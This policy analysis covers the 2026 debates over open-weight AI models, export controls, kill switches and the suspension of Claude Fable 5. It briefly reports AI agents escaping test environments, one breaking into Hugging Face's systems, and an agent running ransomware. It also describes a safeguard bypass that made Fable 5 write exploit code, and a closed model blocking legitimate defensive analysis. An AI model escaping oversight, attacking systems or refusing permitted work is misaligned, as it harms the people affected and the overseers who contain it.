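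| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence needed |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Copy on other machines abroad | Licence needed |

With an automatic licence, a company reports the export and can generally go ahead at once, so the draft wouldn't stop Moonshot from publishing the successor to K3. But Moonshot would have to apply for a licence before publishing the model, and could rent it to foreigners without one. This gives the company a small additional reason to keep a model closed, which would become a large one if officials stopped granting the licences automatically. The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that the government is making clear that it can cut off the supply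 of open models, though it is not doing so.

The government can use this power only before publication. ChinaTalk suggests that the exemption for public weights gives companies a reason to rush out new releases before the rules take effect.

One part of the notice applied immediately and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies until the final rules replace the draft. Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed their registration and the procedures for open-sourcing, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The account had an interest in reassuring foreign customers. On 20 November the law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the registration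 requirement was in force but that the range of technologies and activities it covers was still unsettled.

Developers have changed what they release. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it in October, and that Tencent did the same with its Hy4 model in November. The proposed ban on exporting offensive tools may have influenced them, but they had other reasons. K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Z.AI was already running security reviews before it released GLM-5.3 in August. It is unclear why Alibaba withheld its newest flagship. The export proposal would explain the timing, but Alibaba had been moving its best models behind an API since at least June.

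### Did Chinese developers copy closed models?

American developers say that their Chinese competitors caught up partly by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from Claude. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in 2025 that they did not deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs, although web pages in their training data contained some.

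RedMonk calls the distillation accusations unsubstantiated. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because the accusers hold the records of who used their models and the accused hold the training data. Distillation is a normal technique when a company applies it to its own models, as Google does to make its small Gemma models from Gemini. The dispute is about permission, and American companies mostly rely on their terms of service, because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's outputs.

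If the accusations are true, a developer that keeps its weights secret can still help competitors by selling access to its model. It can reduce that help by limiting requests and closing suspicious accounts. Alderson notes that distillation works only for a company that already has a strong model to train.

Someone who wants to learn from Kimi K3 faces none of these obstacles. They can generate as many answers as their computers allow without Moonshot knowing, or skip distillation and fine-tune the weights directly. Withholding the weights therefore slows competitors but does not shut them out. A company could protect itself better by not selling access at all, or by selling it only to customers it has vetted, but it would then lose most of the income that made secrecy worthwhile.

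## Nvidia, Anthropic and the 2026 dispute over restricting open models

The launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 started an argument in Washington about whether the US government should restrict open-weight models. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, campaigned against restrictions. Anthropic, which has not published the weights of any Claude model, said it didn't want a ban either but refused to sign Nvidia's letter.

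### Why a chip company wants free models

Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $193.7 billion of its $215.9 billion revenue in the fiscal year ending in January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Models are a complement to these chips because running a model requires hardware.

Closed models need chips too, but one reason for Nvidia to prefer open models is that their lower prices can make people use AI more. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that competition among hosts pushes an open model's price towards the cost of computing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job takes $40 of computing on either kind of model, and that a closed developer charges $100 for it while a company hosting an open model charges $45. If a customer switches to the open model and does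 the same amount of work, it needs no more computing, so Nvidia gains nothing. But if the customer still spends $100, it gets 2.2 times as much work done, and spending on computing rises from $40 to $89.

Nvidia also benefits from having more customers. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* observes that open-weight models spread demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of leading developers. Unlike a small company that runs a downloaded model, a very large buyer can bargain over price or design its own chip, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño.

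In its annual report, Nvidia gives "market development" as its reason for releasing open models more often. These include Nemotron, for software agents, and Cosmos, for robots and other physical systems. Nvidia told investors that hosting companies had cut their costs by up to ten times by running open models on its Blackwell chips. It also publishes data and software libraries with the Nemotron 3 models. Nvidia can reveal more than Moonshot or Meta because it depends so little on selling access to models.

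It is less clear how much Nvidia plans to spend on open models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports $26 billion over five years, based on a financial filing and executives' interviews with WIRED. But according to AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, the $26 billion in the filing is what Nvidia has committed to pay for cloud computing. The stated purposes are research and development and Nvidia's own cloud service, with no mention of open models, so some of the money will probably go to other things. Spread over five years, even the full amount would be only about 2.4% of Nvidia's latest annual revenue each year.

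On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The price includes about $1 billion to retain staff, and the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million. Estrada (2026) concludes that Nvidia is paying mainly for a position at the centre of open-source AI. The year before, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor (Fortune, 2026).

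Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to everyone and that developers would not have to use Nvidia's technology. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) asks whether Nvidia will nevertheless steer developers towards its products. Nvidia could keep Huang's promise and still make its own chips the easiest to choose. The purchase may also make it harder to stop a published model from spreading. Hugging Face is one of the first companies a government would ask to take a model down, and Nvidia will have a commercial reason to resist and the money to do so.

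### Kill switches in chips

Nvidia also opposes kill switches in hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that China's internet regulator summoned the company in the summer of 2025 over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator also claimed that Nvidia could shut the chips down remotely. Some American politicians wanted such controls. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a US lawmaker's proposal to stop smuggling into China by requiring chips to verify their location and restrict whether they start up.

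Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company published in English and Chinese. He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them. He argued that a kill switch built into a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers could look for, and that the same chips run medical scanners and air-traffic systems. He compared it to the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption device with a government backdoor, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them.

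Reber also warned that such controls would damage trust in American technology, comparing them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. A data centre in Brazil, for example, buys expensive chips that it expects to use for years. If Nvidia or the US government could disable them, the data centre would depend on good relations with Washington for all that time. A kill switch would be of no use to the buyer, who might prefer a slower chip from a company that couldn't turn it off. Even the suspicion of a kill switch could lose Nvidia sales, so the company had good reason to deny the Chinese claim publicly.

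A kill switch in chips could also restore some control over open-weight models. Nobody can recall the copies of Kimi K3, but anyone able to disable the chips could stop the copies running on them. This would be crude, because it would also stop everything else the owner was running on those chips.

Reber's objections apply much more to remote shutdown than to a check that only reports a chip's location. Nvidia has since accepted some location checks. In November 2026, as Congress investigated chip smuggling to China, the company announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

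### Eight days in July

US officials had considered restricting Chinese open-weight models before K3 appeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), relying on unnamed sources, describes several plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would effectively have barred Americans from accessing their technology without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked these plans, but some of those officials had left by July 2026.

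Axios reported on 20 July that K3's success had revived the idea of restricting open models. The day before, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said that these developers or their allies brought the administration a new proposal for a ban every three to five months. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban.

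Over the next few days, officials turned to distillation. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended open models but called large-scale, covert distillation unacceptable, and the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that focusing on distillation would let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general. On 23 July, British and American government evaluators announced that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, which weakened the case for emergency measures.

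On 24 July Huang published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) in his first post on X. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories that day. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and the copy on Microsoft's website now lists more than 250 companies and other organisations. The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and to pay for shared datasets and testing tools.

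On 27 July, Nvidia and more than 30 other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop free tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. The table compares the letter's signatories with the alliance members named in Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. A dash means Shivam's partial list doesn't include the company.

| Company | Main products | Letter | Alliance |
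|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | Yes | Yes |
| AMD | Chips | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Business software and services | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Services for people who share and use models | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellite internet and Grok models | Yes | Yes |
| Adobe | Design software | No | Yes |
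| Meta | Advertising and, since 2026, access to models | Yes | – |
| Mistral | AI models and services | Yes | – |
| Palantir | Data software for governments and companies | Yes | – |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and closed models | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Closed models | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Closed models | No | No |

Many of the signatories earn money when people run open models or save money by using them. DoorDash, a food delivery company, uses the open model Kimi for some internal tasks. Google and OpenAI had less obvious reasons to sign, since they sell access to closed models. But Google also gives away its Gemma models and OpenAI has published gpt-oss, so restrictions on open weights could affect both companies.

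The letter also committed its signatories to very little, whereas alliance members are expected to contribute research or code. Microsoft, for example, offered tools for finding software bugs, and Hugging Face offered a safer file format for storing models. OpenAI may have signed mainly to avoid appearing to oppose open models. Two days before Huang published the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models.

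### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

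His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military domination or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so this danger would be much the same whether or not Chinese companies published theirs. He also worried about misuse, where he thought open weights could be more dangerous than closed ones because the developer loses control of them.

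Amodei proposed three measures:

- stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling;
- deter industrial-scale distillation;
- require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

These proposals would also help Anthropic commercially. The first would slow its Chinese competitors and cost Nvidia sales, and the second would make Claude harder to copy. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but open-weight developers would probably find them harder to pass, because they cannot make up for a model's weaknesses by monitoring customers.

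Anthropic's business depends on keeping its weights secret. It sells access to Claude at premium prices, was valued by investors at $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Publishing Claude's weights would let other hosts undercut Anthropic's prices, which are already under pressure from other developers' free models. In October Anthropic's head of international business, Guillaume Princen, told Bloomberg TV that open models carry more risk "by definition". Bergen and Mackenzie, in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*, point out that Princen leads some of its sales work and that Anthropic was losing ground to open models in countries worried about relying on American AI.

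Amodei's post explains why publishing a dangerous model would be risky, but not why Anthropic has not published any of its models. By his own account, a small or old Claude model without dangerous capabilities would be a public good. The Manhattan Institute says the leading developers withhold even their older models partly because they fear distillation. That is a commercial reason, though Anthropic also regards distillation as a security problem because it helps China catch up. Commercial interest explains Anthropic's decision to keep all its models closed better than safety does, though safety could justify withholding the best ones.

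It is better to judge both companies' arguments on their merits than by the companies' interests. Nvidia would want open models to spread even if the models were dangerous, and Anthropic would profit from restrictions even if they did no good, but neither interest shows that the company's arguments are wrong.

### Do open models help defenders or attackers more?

Nvidia and its allies argue that defenders need models they can run themselves:

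1. Attackers already use capable AI.
2. Defenders need AI of similar ability to find weaknesses and respond to attacks.
3. The provider of a closed model may refuse to help a defender, because defensive work can look like an attack.
4. Defenders therefore need capable models that no provider can restrict, which means open-weight models.

There is good evidence that attackers use AI. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, which it called the first ransomware operation run entirely by an AI agent. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that state-linked attackers had used Claude, a closed model, for espionage, so keeping a model closed doesn't prevent misuse.

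The best evidence that closed models can fail defenders comes from Hugging Face. In July an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from a safety test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked a closed model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked parts of the work. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Hugging Face did not name the closed model, but The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* guesses that it was Claude Fable 5.

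A restriction on Chinese models could have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM 5.2. But the incident shows only that defenders need some capable open-weight model, and GLM 5.2 was good enough though it was not the best model available. A closed provider could also relax its safeguards for verified defenders. That would work for a company that registered before an attack, but the company would still depend on the provider's permission.

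Amodei's argument for caution is that attackers may gain more than defenders from a published model:

1. Attackers can download the same model as defenders.
2. They can remove its safeguards, and nobody can watch what they do or cut them off.
3. In some fields, attacking is much faster or easier than defending.
4. Publishing a sufficiently capable model could therefore do more harm than good, so developers should test it first.

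The signatories of Nvidia's letter agree that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they dispute that attackers would gain more than defenders. They expect a large community of researchers to find flaws in open models and develop safeguards for them. Amodei thinks openness is at least as likely to favour attackers.

His example is biology, where a very capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Defenders have a better chance in cybersecurity, because a company can use the same model to find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, so defenders might have the tools they need and still lose. The balance between attack and defence may well vary by field,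 which makes a general rule for or against open weights hard to justify.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. During those months, defenders can use the best closed models to look for flaws before attackers have an uncontrolled model of the same ability, but only if the closed models' providers are willing to help.

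Nvidia's allies and Amodei agree that the government should not ban open models. They disagree mainly about what should happen before a release. The signatories want protections against "real and demonstrated harms", but they don't say that developers should have to pass a test first. Amodei wants testing to be compulsory. His position is stronger for models near a dangerous level of ability, because by the time an open model has caused harm, it is too late to stop its release. Testing costs money, but he would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academics. A requirement in one country wouldn't cover models from elsewhere, and Amodei acknowledges that China would have to take part.

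### What the US government had decided by December

By early December 2026 the US government had not banned open-weight models or restricted their release. In August the White House completed a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit advanced models for a security review before release. The framework exempts open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the text, which states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

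Exempting open models from government review is strange if the aim is safety, because nobody can undo their release, while developers can still correct or withdraw the closed models that the government does review. The exemption makes more sense as a way to help competitors of the largest AI companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

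The administration has not decided what to do about Chinese models. In November officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose when they use them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen, would have to disclose this on its website. Despite Bessent's threat in July, the government had not sanctioned or restricted any Chinese AI company. A ban on weights that people can already download would be very hard to enforce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

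Congress has considered measures that would go further. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Amodei's proposal. It would require companies that train frontier models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its Democratic co-author was still rewriting it in November. That month, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to stop federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Both will lose their chairs in January because Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections.

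On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models. Huang had just returned to Nvidia, eleven days after resigning over a personal scandal. People familiar with the matter said Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed the board to reinstate him, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open models.

Nvidia and Anthropic were among the six companies that met officials on 3 December to discuss a voluntary AI accord they had signed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House's summary of the meeting did not mention open weights.

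## Governments and the off switch: SB 1047 and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Two years before Washington argued over Kimi K3, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. The governor vetoed it. In June 2026 the US government used an order under export law to stop Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. Both the bill and the order relied on the developer to shut the model down, so neither could have stopped copies that other people had downloaded.

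### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations at a cost above $10 million. *SB 1047* (June 2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing needed to be covered.

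Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version both houses passed that August, this meant stopping:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model that the developer controls;
- all derivatives of the model that the developer controls, including unmodified copies.

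The developer also had to write down when it would use this power, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

It took several drafts to limit the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The blogger Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, quotes an amendment that confined the duty to computers in the "custody, control, or possession" of the developer or of a company running a large computing cluster. The committee's June version listed "a covered model" without this limit, although the committee assured open-source developers in its analysis that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". The August text added the limit.

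Zvi, who supported the bill, complained that open-weight developers had won an exemption from the shutdown duty because they could not comply with it. But a duty to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing covered models, since no developer could meet it. To allow publication, legislators had to apply safety requirements before release, while the developer could still decide against it, and SB 1047 also did this.

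The bill would also have required cloud companies to have a kill switch. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to be able to shut down everything that customer was using to train or run models. This could have stopped some copies of a published model, but only those run by very large customers of cloud companies that California could regulate.

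### Why open developers still objected

The shutdown duty applied only to models the developer controlled, but the duties before release took account of what other people might do with a model afterwards. A developer had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from doing so, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

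Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for altered versions until someone did enough fine-tuning to count as the developer of a new model. That threshold was nearly a third of the computing power that made the original a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that anyone could guarantee safety across so wide a range. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, whereas OpenAI reported that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first figure is about 65 million times the second.

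Brooks (2024), Stability AI's policy head, argued in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill would hold a developer responsible for a model even after sophisticated criminals had spent $10 million modifying it. He compared the duty to trace a model's actions to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. He also wrote that only earlier drafts had required a shutdown capability. The passed bill still required one, but no longer for the millions of downloaded copies he was worried about.

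House Science Committee Democrats in Washington predicted in a letter that developers would stop releasing open-source models because of this liability. Small companies would then lose models they could not afford to train themselves. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but wrote to Wiener that it needed changes to avoid harming open source. Meta, which was then publishing its best models, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

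These critics often described the duty as stricter than it was. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The main penalty was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. The penalty applied only if the violation had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could also award damages.

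Even so, an open-weight developer would have had more trouble showing reasonable care, because it cannot rely on monitoring its customers and must show before release that altered versions will be safe enough. The bill required developers to describe how their tests dealt with such alterations, and OpenAI ran roughly this kind of test a year later when it trained gpt-oss to be harmful. OpenAI could afford that work, and a developer spending over $100 million on training presumably could too, so the bill's cost threshold addressed much of the worry about small companies, but not the worry that large ones would stop publishing weights.

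### Supporters and the veto

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the lawyer Lawrence Lessig supported SB 1047, calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that more than 100 current and former employees of AI-related companies signed another letter in favour. Elon Musk also supported the bill, although his company xAI was publishing open-weight models.

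According to *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, Anthropic came to regard the bill as good on balance after legislators made a change it wanted. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that California's attorney general could no longer sue a company over careless safety practices alone, and had to wait until critical harm had happened or was imminent. A lawsuit at that point might still shut down a closed model, but it could not shut down one that had already been published.

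Business groups and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and the amount of computing used to train them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted the rules to depend on whether a model was making critical decisions or being used in a high-risk setting.

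Newsom's message mentioned neither open-source models nor the shutdown duty, so it doesn't support the common idea that he vetoed the bill to protect open models. Kimi K3 supports his first objection, because it came close to the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations and SB 1047's original threshold would have missed it. His other proposal suits closed models better than published ones, because a developer that has published its weights does not know whether someone is using the model to sort photos or run a power station.

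### What later laws kept

Newsom set up a group of experts after the veto, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower successor, SB 53. A press release from the California State Senate describes the bill as writing into law promises that developers had already made. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It dropped SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown capability and yearly outside audits, and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also relies on published plans and incident reports.

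Another Californian law, the AI Transparency Act, comes closer to a recall. It requires companies that offer popular image, video and audio generators to include a hidden label in their models' output. If such a company learns that a licensee has altered a model so that it can no longer add the label, the company must revoke the licence. GitHub, Hugging Face and others asked for amendments because open-source licences are normally perpetual and irrevocable. A developer could write a revocable licence instead, but revoking it would not stop the altered copy from running.

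The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a broader power. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this part of the Act since August 2026. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

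If the Commission ordered Anthropic to withdraw a Claude model, Anthropic could cut off every customer in Europe within hours. Moonshot could not do the same for copies of Kimi K3 on other companies' servers. The Act defines the recall of an AI *system* as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use, but does not separately define the recall of a model. It is also unclear whether a developer would be fined for failing to recall copies it does not control.

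According to the Act's preamble, compliance may be harder to ensure once a developer has released a model as open source. Duties that apply before release therefore matter more. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's and low enough to include the largest Chinese training runs. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, and they cannot use the exemption for open-source models.

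### An export rule that favoured publishing

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule mainly limited exports of advanced chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies based in close allied countries. Published weights needed no licence, whatever the model's size.

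This exemption gave companies an incentive to publish their weights. A company would need the government's permission to put its closed model in a data centre in Brazil, even if its own staff guarded the weights, but it could publish the same weights online without permission, and anyone in Brazil or China could then download them. The Commerce Department exempted published weights because American export law generally doesn't cover published information, and because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, when no open-weight model had crossed the threshold.

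Open releases also loosened the controls on closed models, because the rule did not apply to a closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. A leading developer might therefore have gained a little from a competitor's open release, or from releasing the weights of one of its own older models.

But the incentive was weak. Renting a model to foreigners through an API required no licence for its weights, so a developer could serve most of its customers from the United States. Few developers would have given up their income from selling access just to avoid some paperwork. China's draft of October 2026 is less generous to publishers because it would require a licence for open releases too.

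On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the American rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the many countries it had placed in a lower tier. The controls on weights therefore had no time to influence any developer's choice.

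### Three days on sale, then eighteen days under control

The next American attempt to control a model through export law covered access to the model as well as its weights. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme.

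At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

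| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Government approves access for some US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Back for those US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

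The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The article describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model. It also warns companies that their software might be sending requests to Fable 5 automatically. A business could therefore lose part of its service even if no employee had chosen to use the model.

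The government's reasons for the order are not fully certain. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and that officials had offered only spoken evidence. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos 5's abilities this way, but only anonymous sources support it.

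Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. It found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and it chose the tests. If the result is right, the order did little to keep these abilities from attackers. The government could suspend Fable 5 because Anthropic ran it, but had no similar way to stop people using their own copies of Kimi.

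The order is easier to defend if officials feared that the same trick would unlock much more. They would then have needed time to find out, and a temporary suspension gave them that time through a measure whose effects the government could reverse. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. A letter without detailed reasons does not seem to meet that standard, even if the concern behind it was genuine.

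On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The Next Web reported that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Some outlets attributed the reversal to industry complaints and worries about foreign competition, but neither explanation is confirmed.

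Anthropic restored customers' access with a newly trained filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Customers worried about government influence could not escape it by switching to OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

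### Did buyers turn to models that nobody can withdraw?

Foreign buyers had reasons to worry about American suppliers before Fable 5 existed. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off its services to the court, but that autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. In a Gartner survey that year, 61% of technology managers in Western Europe expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local or regional cloud companies.

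The survey is good evidence of anxiety about withdrawal, which the US military has also felt about an American supplier. It is weaker evidence about AI models, because it measured intentions about cloud computing. A company can also move to a European cloud and still rent a closed model there.

The suspension of Fable 5 may have led some customers to switch to open-weight models, but the usage figures are hard to interpret. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's service more than tripled between April and July 2026, and the suspension covered more than half of June. The monthly figures do not separate the days before the order from the days after it, and Kimi K3's release in July could account for some of the increase. Customers who lost Fable 5 could also switch immediately to Opus 4.8 instead of an open model.

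Price alone could explain much of the increase. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, with a million tokens priced at $10 for input and $50 for output, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Kimi K3 cost about a third as much to use as Fable 5. Customers also had other reasons to leave Anthropic. It kept their data for 30 days to investigate misuse, a policy it admitted had "real costs" with customers, and many users found its safeguards too broad.

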